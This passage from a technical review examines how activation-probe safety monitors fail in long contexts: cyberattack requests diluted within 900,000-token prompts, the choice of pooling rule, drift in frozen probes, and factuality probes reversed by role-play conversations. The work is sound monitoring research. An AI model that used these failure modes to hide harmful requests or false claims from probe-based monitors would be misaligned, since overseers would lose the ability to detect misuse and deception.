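| Attention | 19.49% | 92.21% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with hard maximum | 24.13% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 18.33% | 0.87% | 23.40% |
| Rolling-window attention | 16.71% | 9.96% | 0.37% |

Averages over the whole prompt still miss nearly all the attacks, and rules that look for a local peak still catch at least 90% of them. But rolling-window attention now misses three times as many long attacks as before, so the 3.03% in the main results depends partly on how many false alarms are accepted.

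### Pooling or drift

The two linear probes provide the cleanest comparison because they are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine scores at test time. They perform about equally well on short prompts. On long prompts, using a moving average cuts the share of attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. The probe's direction must therefore still detect attacks in long prompts, because no rule for combining scores could have achieved this otherwise.

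The moving-average probe flags more prompts overall, which by itself lowers the miss rate. But a monitor that flagged 13.55% of prompts at random would still miss 86% of the attacks. With the stricter cutoff, the moving-average probe clearly separates attacks from harmless prompts, catching 95% of long attacks while flagging 4% of harmless prompts. Replacing attention pooling with a hard maximum gives a similar result.

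The comparison has two small weaknesses. The team chose the best of 100 training runs separately for each row, so the two linear probes may have different directions. The linear probes were also poorly trained. They did much worse than ordinary logistic regression on a set of public classification tasks, and the team attributes this to training settings tuned for larger probes. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a drop of 97 percentage points.

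The position of the request matters more. When the request is at the start of a prompt, later tokens cannot change its activations, so drift cannot affect them. The mean-pooled probe missed 229 of what appear to be 231 long attacks, so it must have missed almost all of those with the request at the start. Dilution alone is therefore enough to make the probe fail.

Success on requests at the start therefore doesn't test the probe on activations deep in a context. Only the other two placements do, and neither the main results nor the appendices report them separately. The overall miss rate still limits how high the rate at any one placement could be. The rolling-window attention probe missed 7 of the 231 prompts. If each placement accounts for a third of the prompts, and all seven misses had the request at the very end, the miss rate there would be 7 out of 77, or 9%, which is close to the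 8.58% on short prompts. So if the probe was responding to the requests, large drift at the end of the prompt is unlikely.

The probe may have been responding to something else. When tested with a hard maximum under the stricter cutoff, it missed 24% of short attacks but only 2% of long ones. Extra text can only raise the maximum score, but ordinary code set off this probe in about 4% of harmless prompts, which on its own would lower the miss rate from 24% to about 23%. The long attacks use different requests, though these don't seem much easier to detect. When prompted to classify the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed only slightly fewer long attacks than short ones.

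A likely explanation is that the surrounding code set off the probe. The team filled the harmless prompts with repositories related to the coding request, and presumably did the same for the attacks. Code related to a cyberattack may well include exploits or hacking tools, and a probe that fires on such code would flag the prompt even if it could not detect the request itself. Some of this code would be near the start of the prompt, so these detections also wouldn't show that the probe works far into a long prompt.

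The false-alarm rate also gives evidence about drift, regardless of where the request appears in a prompt. Every long harmless prompt contains hundreds of thousands of tokens deep in the context. If activations drifted steadily towards the "attack" side of the probe as the context grew, rolling-window attention would flag nearly all of these prompts, but it flags only 1.23%. The false-alarm rate can't rule out drift in the other direction, which would hide attacks without raising false alarms.

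The high false alarm rates under the hard maximum are ambiguous for a similar reason. They could arise because a long prompt gives the probe many independent chances to fire, or because activations move closer to the cutoff later in the prompt. Recording the position of the highest-scoring token would help distinguish these explanations, since chance errors should be spread evenly along the prompt, while drift should concentrate them towards the end. In the attack prompts, that position would also show whether the probe fired on the request or on the code.

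Two further controls would be simple to run. The first is to remove the harmful request from each prompt but keep the repositories. If the probe still flags a prompt, it is responding to the code. The second is adapted from *LongGuard* (2026), which studies text-based safety classifiers and repeats an unsafe passage until it fills the whole context. This lengthens the prompt without diluting the unsafe text. If a mean-pooled probe worked on such prompts, dilution would explain its usual failure, but if it still failed, something about length itself would have to be responsible.

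Even if these controls confirmed that pooling explains nearly everything, the result would apply only to concepts that depend little on context. For example, a request for help with a cyberattack means much the same thing whether it follows ten tokens of code or 900,000. Padding a prompt with code does not test concepts whose expression depends on the earlier conversation, as in the flat-earth role-play.

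### Text classifiers on the same prompts

Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini models to read the prompts as text and judge whether they were attacks:

| Model | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite classifies prompts directly, without a separate step that pools token scores, yet it misses more than half of the long attacks. Failure on long prompts is therefore not unique to probes, and changing the pooling rule cannot fix every such failure. Presumably, information about the request is lost inside the smaller model, perhaps because attention spreads over many tokens.

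The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still catches 94% of long attacks when asked. The model can therefore use the relevant information at these lengths, even though the mean-pooled probe fails. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts literal facts almost perfectly from any depth in the paper's test documents.

This comparison is limited because the classification prompt tells Gemini what to look for, whereas the probe reads activations from ordinary processing, without that instruction. A model may be able to find a harmful request when asked to, even if it doesn't represent the request prominently at other times.

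### The cost of training on long prompts

Training on long prompts also solves much of the problem. An attention probe whose training data included long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17% of long harmless prompts. The same architecture trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of long attacks. Attention pooling can therefore work at this length if the probe learns suitable weights.

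However, training on long prompts required 22 times the computing resources. Activations from prompts of up to a million tokens do not all fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the team had to load them in portions throughout training. Even for a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activations for a single 900,000-token prompt would take 7.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

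Kramár and colleagues had to use smaller batches and carefully mix short and long prompts within each pass over the data. A custom loading system let them use the chips about five times as efficiently. Evaluation was also difficult, so they split the long test set across many machines. A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for one final probe, but it adds up quickly for a team comparing hundreds of designs.

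The rolling-window probe comes close to the long-trained one without training on long prompts. The difference between miss rates of 3.03% and 1.34% is too small to mean much with only 231 prompts. The comparison is also imprecise because the team evaluated the long-trained probe separately, and neither of its rates on long prompts corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 231 or 812.

The success of the probe trained on long prompts doesn't distinguish pooling from drift. Training on long prompts could have fixed dilution by teaching the probe to give the request more weight, or fixed drift by changing the direction the probe reads. Changing the pooling rule of a probe trained on short prompts is more informative, because the direction stays the same.

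The team found another successful design with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that takes the maximum and the minimum of each head's scores over the prompt. This probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Its weights were trained only on short prompts, as the paper says, but the scores that guided the search were based partly on long prompts, so those prompts influenced its design.

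### Short tests favour the wrong rule

On short text, averages over the whole prompt often perform best. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, where the model's answer could lead to serious harm. Their training texts were about 20 to 200 words long, and none of their data exceeded 4,000 tokens. Attention pooling and mean pooling were among the best rules they tested, while the maximum and the highest windowed average were usually worse.

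They suggest that a high-stakes label often depends on the whole conversation, which the highest score alone doesn't capture. For instance, their attention probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit because of the word "emergency". A rule that uses only the highest score would be especially prone to such errors.

Dilution can appear at these lengths too. McKenzie and colleagues found that placing a dangerous request inside harmless text could lower the probe's score. In one example, a request for advice on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. They noticed this in a small set of handwritten examples and did not measure how the effect grows with length.

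Kramár and colleagues saw the same preference for attention pooling when they tried their probes on public classification tasks with another model, Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary attention pooling did slightly better than the hard maximum. Among their probes for cyberattacks, ordinary attention pooling also had one of the lowest false alarm rates on short prompts and an unremarkable miss rate. A developer who tested only on short prompts could easily choose it and would then miss 88% of attacks in very long prompts.

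Similar problems arise when a probe monitors a model's reasoning as it is being written. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) notes that a running mean becomes smoother and less responsive as the reasoning grows longer, while scores without any pooling are unstable. The way the mean updates explains the first observation. When token $n+1$ arrives with score $s_{n+1}$, the mean $A_n$ changes to

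$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,(s_{n+1} - A_n)$$

After 60,000 tokens, a new token moves the mean by only 1/60,000 of the difference between its score and the mean. Kramár and colleagues derive a similar formula for attention pooling, in which the fraction is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. That share also tends to shrink as the text grows, unless the new token has an unusually high weight. With the formula, updating attention pooling as a text grows takes little compute, but the probe can still become slow to respond to new tokens.

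No independent team appears to have repeated the tests at 900,000 tokens. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline on four other tasks, including detecting repetitive reasoning and unsafe prompts in several languages, but these tasks don't isolate the effect of prompt length. The length results therefore come from only one model, one kind of misuse and a few hundred long attack prompts.

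## Controlled tests of what probes can read at different depths

Kramár and colleagues scored whole prompts, so failures in pooling token scores could hide any change in the activations. Probing a single chosen token avoids this problem because the experimenter controls what comes before the token and doesn't need a rule for combining scores.

The experimenter can refit the probe at each depth or use one frozen probe throughout. Refitting tests only whether the information is still there, while a frozen probe also tests whether the model still encodes it in roughly the same direction. Only a frozen probe's success is therefore direct evidence that tools trained on short text can still work in long contexts.

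Suppose that in short prompts, insecure code has an average activation of (3, 3) and safe code (1, 1). The toy probe, with $w$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $b$ = −2, scores them 1 and −1. Fifty thousand tokens into a session, the averages have moved to (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the frozen probe scores both 0. A refitted probe with $w$ = (0.5, −0.5) and $b$ = 0 gives 1 and −1 again. Someone who tested only refitted probes would see perfect accuracy at both depths and miss that the original probe had stopped working.

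A frozen probe can also keep working after a fair amount of change. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. If the two classes are $s$ standard deviations apart, activations are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and the concept's direction has turned by an angle $\varphi$, then

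$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s$ = 3, the AUROC is 0.98 before any rotation, 0.97 after 30°, 0.86 after 60° and 0.64 after 80°. AUROC also ignores the cutoff, so it can't detect an equal shift in all the scores.

### Refitted probes that locate an answer

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal where in the prompt an answer is. ("Depth" in the title refers to layers.) They compared transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two. Transformers use attention, while state-space models carry a fixed-size memory from token to token.

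In one task, the prompt lists 35 pairs of random identifiers and asks for the partner of one of them. In the other, it contains 13 documents, one of which answers a question. Hoang and colleagues moved the answer between 11 places in the list or seven places among the documents. They then trained a linear probe at each layer to name the place from the activation of the prompt's last token. These are the average accuracies at each model's best layer:

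| Models | Pairs, answer in the middle | Pairs, answer at the end | Documents, answer in the middle | Documents, answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 88.2% | over 90% | 51.7% | over 90% |
| State-space models | 40.7% | over 90% | 15.2% | over 90% |
| Hybrids | 98.2% | over 97% | 43.2% | 87.5% |
| Guessing | 9.1% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The probes for state-space models do barely better than guessing when the answer is in the middle document, likely because of how these models store information. In Mamba2, one of the models tested, each new token multiplies the stored contribution of earlier tokens by a factor below 1. If the factor were always 0.999, 37% of a contribution would survive 1,000 tokens, but almost nothing would survive 60,000. The real factors vary with the input, so a model can learn to keep some information for longer.

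Part of the dip in the middle may come from the task. Suppose the model's internal estimate of the location is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of half the gap between neighbouring places. A probe would then be right 84% of the time at either end of the list but only 68% in the middle, where an error in either direction can lead to a wrong answer. Lower accuracy in the middle doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents those locations less precisely.

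The choice of layer also matters. On the document task, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 75.8% of the time at its best layer, near the middle of the model, and 51.9% at the last layer. Probing only the last layer would underestimate how much information the model had.

Hybrids are relevant here because public SAEs exist for one of them, Qwen3.5, which uses full attention in every fourth layer. The probe for its 2-billion-parameter version reached 97.2% on the pairs and 65.4% on the documents, so replacing most of the full-attention layers did not make the answer's location hard to read at this length.

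The probe always reads the last token of prompts of similar length, so these results do not test how depth affects a probe. Moving the answer changes its distance from that token, but the token's depth stays about the same. The prompts are also short. Hoang and colleagues don't give token counts, but 35 pairs of 36-character identifiers probably come to about 2,000 tokens.

An earlier study, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), used the same design with up to 100 pairs or 30 documents, probably about 5,000 tokens. Hoang and colleagues cite it as evidence that a transformer can encode an answer's location without using that information in its output. A refitted probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe reads.

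### Long-context models probed on short prompts

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, studied how position encoding affects what a probe can read. They used six versions of a 665-million-parameter model trained by another team, two for each of three designs. The first design uses RoPE and global attention in every layer. The second also uses RoPE in every layer, but half its layers use local attention with a reach of 128 tokens. The third has the same mix of local and global layers but uses RoPE only in the local ones, so its global layers have no position encoding. Each design has one version trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens and another trained further on sequences of 32,000.

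The prompts list 20 objects and the boxes they are in, in statements such as "the hat is in Box C". At each box letter, Enouen and Galhotra read the activation entering layer 15 and trained one probe to predict the item's place in the list and another to predict the object. They trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| Design | Place in list, 16K version | Place in list, 32K version | Object, 16K version | Object, 32K version |
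|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, global layers only | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| RoPE, local and global layers | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| RoPE in local layers only | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Guessing | 5% | 5% | about 1.2% | about 1.2% |

Removing RoPE from the global layers makes an item's place harder for a probe to read but leaves the object almost perfectly readable. A probe's success can therefore depend on whether the property it reads involves order. But the object appears only about four tokens before the box letter, so reading it doesn't require information from far back in the context.

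The labels "16K" and "32K" refer to the models' training, not the probe's prompts. Twenty such statements total about 140 tokens, only slightly more than one local layer can reach. In a 16,000-token prompt, that reach would cover less than 1% of the text. Enouen and Galhotra expect order to become harder to represent as the reach shrinks relative to the context, but they leave this for later work.

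The tests of the models' answers did use long prompts. At 16,000 tokens, each model had to retrieve the number stored under one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys shared two words, the model with RoPE in every layer and no local layers was right 84.6% of the time, and the model with RoPE only in its local layers was right 57.4% of the time. When a task instead required every value stored under a key, the first model scored 35.0% and the second 80.8%. The second model is better at finding relevant material but worse at choosing between similar items. This fits the probing results, but doesn't show what a probe would read 16,000 tokens into a prompt.

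### Frozen probes for position

In *SWAN-GPT*, Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025) tested frozen probes on positions outside those used to train them. They trained a model without position encoding on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Such a model can still compute a token's position from how much text precedes it. They then trained each probe on a different range of positions to predict a token's position from its activation, and tested the probes on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

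The probes predicted well beyond the range of positions they were trained on, up to position 1,024, where they all failed regardless of their training range. The limit was therefore the model's training length, not the probes'. Beyond that point, the model's loss also rose sharply, and its sixth layer, which normally attends most to the nearest tokens, spread its attention almost evenly over the preceding 256.

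This result is encouraging for tools used within a model's context window, since the direction that encodes position stayed usable beyond the positions the probes were trained on. But position is unusual because it changes steadily along a text, and the range was tiny. The result doesn't establish that a direction for insecure code would stay usable from token 1,000 to token 60,000.

Puvvada and colleagues also tested their own design, which combines global layers that have no position encoding with local layers that use RoPE and a 512-token attention window. Probes on the global layers could hardly predict position. In a model like this, positional drift should do little harm to probes for other properties, since the activations contain little linear information about position.

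By contrast, Enouen and Galhotra's probe could read an item's place in 83% of cases from a model of similar design. The results may differ because their lists were short enough for the local layers to attend nearly all the way back to the start. If so, probes for order could do much worse on long prompts in such models.

### From isolated words to sentences

A small amount of context can make a frozen probe fail. Busigin and Pinter (*Inside the LLM Word Factory*, 2026) studied how models reassemble words split into several tokens. They artificially split words that normally form a single token, then measured the cosine similarity, near the model's final layer, between the activation at the last fragment and that of the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

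They then built a probe to predict from earlier layers whether the reassembly would succeed. Its direction is the difference between the average activations of the most and least successful fifths of the splits, scaled to length 1:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert}$$

Busigin and Pinter fitted this direction on words preceded only by a start marker, then applied it to other split words inside Wikipedia sentences. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 in sentences. Across 12 models, the AUROC at the corresponding early layer was at most 0.04 lower in sentences than on isolated words.

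In later layers, the frozen probe got worse in all 12 models. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, but stayed above 0.8 in GPT-J-6B and Gemma 2 2B. Probes refitted on the sentences stayed accurate through the same layers, so the information was still there, but the direction learned from isolated words no longer captured it well.

Two details make the size of the fall harder to interpret. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.75 to 0.80 on isolated words, so it had less room to fall. Busigin and Pinter also measured success again in each sentence, so a word's label could change from success in isolation to failure in context. This change in labels alone can't explain why the probe worked at the early layer and then got worse, because the labels were the same at every layer.

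Their explanation is that information from earlier text has barely reached the last fragment at the early layer, but mixes into its activation in later layers. If this also holds for longer texts, frozen probes should be safer in early layers than in middle ones. However, early layers are less useful for detecting things like deception, which depend on earlier text.

Going from no context to one sentence is also very different from going from 1,000 tokens to 60,000. The probe's training data had no preceding text, whereas most activations in an SAE's 1,024-token excerpts have hundreds of tokens before them. Most of the change might happen within the first few dozen tokens. Sorting the sentences by how many words precede the split word would give a first indication of whether it does.

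### Frozen probes under more interference

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for frozen probes. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words and adds 64 random tokens as interference. The model must then give the action word that goes with one of the nouns. The pairs change in every prompt, so the model can't answer from general knowledge. A probe reads the answer from the last token's activation.

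They use the probe to detect when the model is about to answer wrongly. The score is the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if the probe and the model disagree. They compare this score's AUROC with that of the model's own confidence. In one experiment, they froze the probe and changed the prompts. These are the average gains over the model's confidence for six models:

| Change to the prompts | Average gain in AUROC |
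|---|---|
| None | 0.120 |
| New nouns and action words | 0.110 |
| New filler text | 0.104 |
| New amount of interference | 0.086 |
| New words and new filler text | 0.074 |
| New amount of interference and new filler text | 0.073 |

The gain stayed positive for every model under each single change. Changing the amount of interference reduced the gain most, by more than a quarter on average, with decreases in five of the six models. When two changes were combined, the gain became negative for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

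The gain can stay nearly steady even when the probe gets much worse. If the probe-based score fell from 0.90 to 0.72 while the model's confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.62, the gain would only shrink from 0.12 to 0.10. Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report the frozen probe's own accuracy under these changes. They also don't explain how a classifier with one output per action word can handle action words it has never seen, which makes the new-vocabulary result hard to interpret.

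The main prompts are only about 100 tokens long, and the paper doesn't report the new amount of interference. The longest filler it specifies is 256 tokens, in a separate experiment on correcting the model's answers.

### The same passage at several depths

None of these studies reads activations tens of thousands of tokens into a context. Some of the lengths below are rough estimates from the prompts' contents:

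| Study | Probe | What the probe reads | Longest context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues | refitted | where the answer is | about 2,000 |
| *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* | refitted | where the answer is | about 5,000 |
| Enouen and Galhotra | refitted | an item's place in a list, or an object | about 140 |
| Puvvada and colleagues | frozen | a token's position | 2,048 |
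| Busigin and Pinter | frozen and refitted | whether the model reassembled a word | one sentence |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | frozen | which action word goes with a noun | about 100 in the main runs; unstated for the frozen test |

A controlled experiment would place the same passage after different amounts of filler and apply the same frozen probe each time. To test this for insecure code, researchers could collect 1,000 short pieces of code, half with a security hole, and train a linear probe on them in short prompts. They would then place each piece from a new set after 1,000, 8,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of filler and apply the probe to the same tokens of the piece at every depth.

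The shortest condition should contain some filler. Otherwise, the comparison would include the effect of going from no context to some context, which was enough to harm Busigin and Pinter's probe. It would also help to keep the last few hundred tokens before the code identical at every depth, because nearby text probably influences an activation more than distant text does.

At each depth, researchers would report the original probe's AUROC, the average scores of secure and insecure code, and the AUROC of a refitted probe. These measurements would distinguish a shift in the scores, which a new cutoff can fix, from a change in the direction that separates secure from insecure code. Repeating the test with several kinds of filler would show whether depth or the filler's content caused the effect. However, neutral filler can't reproduce the changes in meaning that a long conversation may cause.

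The experiment can be run with little compute, because a model can process a 60,000-token filler once, store the keys and values from its attention layers, and reuse them for every piece of code. For 1,000 pieces of 100 tokens each, this takes 160,000 tokens of processing instead of about 60 million. With 20 different fillers, each followed by 50 of the pieces, the total would be 1.3 million. If the position encoding changes with the prompt's total length, as it does in the dynamic version of YaRN, the comparison would mix the effect of the filler with the effect of the changed encoding.

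It's unclear whether anyone has run this kind of test with a frozen probe at tens of thousands of tokens. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses a similar setup, placing a target task among filler in contexts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The filler is school math problems with solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated Wikipedia and news text, so readers can separate the effect of its content from the effect of position. The study appears to score the models' answers rather than their activations, but applying a frozen probe to the target task in the same prompts would provide much of the missing evidence.

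Kramár and colleagues' long attack prompts could extend the comparison to about 900,000 tokens. For each placement of the harmful request, the same frozen linear probe would score only the request's tokens, so the result would not depend on pooling or on scores from the surrounding code.

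## Directions whose meaning changes during a conversation

Neutral filler can show how context depth alone affects a probe, but in real conversations the earlier text usually bears on the later text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model can encode an answer as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. They used a frozen probe throughout, and in one case about a hundred tokens were enough to reverse its output.

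### How the probe works

The main experiments used the chat-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The team had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the activation at the answer token. This gave them activations for both the right and wrong answers, regardless of which one Gemma would have chosen.

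The probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is factual. Lampinen and colleagues trained it on 90% of a set of generic questions and summarised its output on other questions with a *margin*:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. Suppose the toy probe from earlier, with $w$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $b$ = −2, is applied to activations of (4, 3) for a factual answer and (1, 2) for a non-factual one. The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the question adds 2 to the margin. If the activations later become (1, 3) and (4, 2), the scores are 0 and 1, and the question adds −1.

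A negative margin means that the difference between the two answers' activations has reversed along the probe's direction. Several simpler failures can't cause this. The offset $b$ cancels in the subtraction, as does any positional drift that shifts both activations by the same vector. Scaling both activations by the same positive factor changes the margin's size but not its sign. Pooling can't be the cause either, because the probe is applied to a single token.

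### Opposite day

The simplest test was a three-turn script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, then answers two questions wrongly. For this test, the team trained the probe only on questions with no preceding text.

Before the script, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to new science questions. After the first turn the separation was much weaker, and by the end the non-factual answers scored higher. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both probes also reversed in another model, Qwen3 14B, although its results were noisier.

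This could mean only that the probe detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary prompts is also the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the factuality probe on every generic question both with and without the opposite-day script, always labelling the true answer as factual, so the new direction had to work whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe worked on generic questions after the conversations they planned to test, which gave it a good chance of still working after those conversations.

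### Two longer conversations

The sturdier probe still reversed in both of the main test conversations. The first is part of a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The team replayed both scripts, which Gemma had not written, with Gemma's name in place of the original model's.

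Margins for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while margins for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. Lampinen and colleagues plot the margins turn by turn but don't list their values. They do list how often Gemma's own answers were factual:

| Questions | Empty prompt | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
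|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The model's answers changed along with the probe's output. The identity questions are only partly generic, since "Are you a large language model?" is somewhat on topic when the model has just called itself a god. The consciousness set is probably small, because all three of its percentages are consistent with a total of 22 questions. Its labels are also open to dispute, because they treat the model's denial of having experiences as factual. The chakras conversation avoids most of this difficulty.

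In addition to the reversal, the probe's scores in the consciousness conversation shifted towards "non-factual" for all answers, right and wrong. A new cutoff could correct this shift in offset. Both effects were fairly stable across layers from around layer 24, where the probe first worked reliably.

### The role matters more than the author

To check whether the result depended on replaying someone else's script, the team also had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The margins changed in much the same way, so it makes little difference whether the model produced the words or only read them as its own earlier turns.

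Similar content presented as fiction changed the margins much less than the conversations did. In two further tests, the user asked for a science fiction story and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margins. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious changed them somewhat more.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The team also extended the chakras conversation with one final exchange, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the factual answers but did not rise above zero.

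Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. It's unclear whether size itself is the cause, because the smallest model may be worse at using context. Results from small research models could still underestimate the problem in larger ones.

### How many tokens it takes

The opposite-day script is 100 to 150 tokens long, including the markers between turns, or about a tenth of a 1,024-token training excerpt. Lampinen and colleagues give no token counts for the longer conversations, but they asked for the story about the sun to be ten pages long, which would be roughly 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. The story had almost no effect, though it was probably dozens of times longer than the script, which reversed the first probe. This comparison is loose because the story test used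 the sturdier probe and different questions.

Comparisons within single conversations give stronger evidence against length as the cause. At the end of the chakras conversation, generic and chakra questions have the same number of tokens before them, but the margin is negative only for the chakra questions. In the argument between two models, the margin both rises and falls even though the context only gets longer.

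A short role-play might therefore break a factuality probe that would still work after a long neutral document. Length still matters indirectly, because a 60,000-token session has far more room to establish a role or a false premise. How long the effect lasts may also matter, and researchers could test this by inserting neutral text between the end of the role-play and the question. In Gemma 3, once this text exceeds 1,024 tokens, local layers can no longer attend directly from the question to the role-play. If the margin recovered around that point, recent text would be responsible for most of the reversal.

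### Words rearranged by a random walk

Artificial tasks give a more exact picture of how much context a change needs. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, a list of words in which each is a neighbour of the one before. The model never saw the grid itself. At each stage, they averaged every word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and measured how close neighbouring words were:

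$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. As the walk continued, $E$ fell, and the averages came to form a map of the grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

Park and colleagues show this map forming between 200 and 1,400 tokens. With ten words arranged in a ring, the ring was already clearer at 400 tokens than at 100. Larger grids needed more context before the model's predictions improved sharply. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ran a replication on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The activations best matched a grid at context lengths ranging from 100 to 1,550 tokens. In some cases the match appeared early and then got worse, so more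 context doesn't always strengthen the new arrangement.

A model can still represent an old meaning after it picks up a new one from context. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the scrambled one. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order, but a probe for the usual order might still have worked. In the chakras result, by contrast, the probe's output changed together with the model's answers.

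The grid may not reflect a change of meaning at all. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) attributes it to *previous-token heads*, attention heads that copy information from one token to the next. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so each word's average activation picks up a little of all its neighbours. The post tests this idea by giving every word a random vector $e_i$ and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

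$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

This one mixing step is enough to produce the grid. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost perpendicular, so any two words have a cosine similarity of about 0 before mixing. Afterwards, the similarity between two neighbouring words in the middle of the grid is about 0.4, while the similarity between words three or more steps apart stays near 0.

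Switching off 32 previous-token heads in Llama-3.1-8B disrupted the grid and cut the probability on valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.30. Switching off 32 *induction heads*, which find what followed the current word earlier in the text, cut it to about 0.40 but left the grid intact. The model can therefore represent the grid and still predict badly. This explanation doesn't account for why the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear when previous-token heads work from the start of a text.

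Lepori and colleagues also found that models often fail to use the map. The models reliably continued a walk that was part of their own reply but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message. They struggled even though the activations matched the grid just as well and only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

### Two readings of a flipped probe

On one reading of the chakras result, the probe has become invalid. Its developers trained it to separate true answers from false ones, but on this topic it now ranks false answers above true ones. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a lie detector built on such a probe would misclassify false claims in the middle of a conversation.

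On the other reading, the probe still works, but its label was too narrow. The direction may always have encoded what the model treats as true in the current context. With an empty prompt, that mostly matches what is true in the world. In the flat-earth role-play, it includes the claim that the earth is flat, so a probe that gives "The earth is flat" a high score there is measuring the model's state correctly. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a version of this reading, attributing the changes to the role the model is playing rather than to a lasting change in its beliefs.

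A monitor for false claims fails under either interpretation, because the user receives a false claim that the probe didn't flag. A better direction might solve the problem if the current one has become invalid. But if the current one tracks truth within the conversation, the developer needs a separate measure of truth outside the conversation, and the model may not have one that a linear probe can read.

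The stable margins for generic questions favour the second reading. If the direction had reversed its meaning, "sound can travel through a vacuum" should have started to score as factual too. The swings in the two-sided argument also fit this reading, because what counts as true changes with the speaker.

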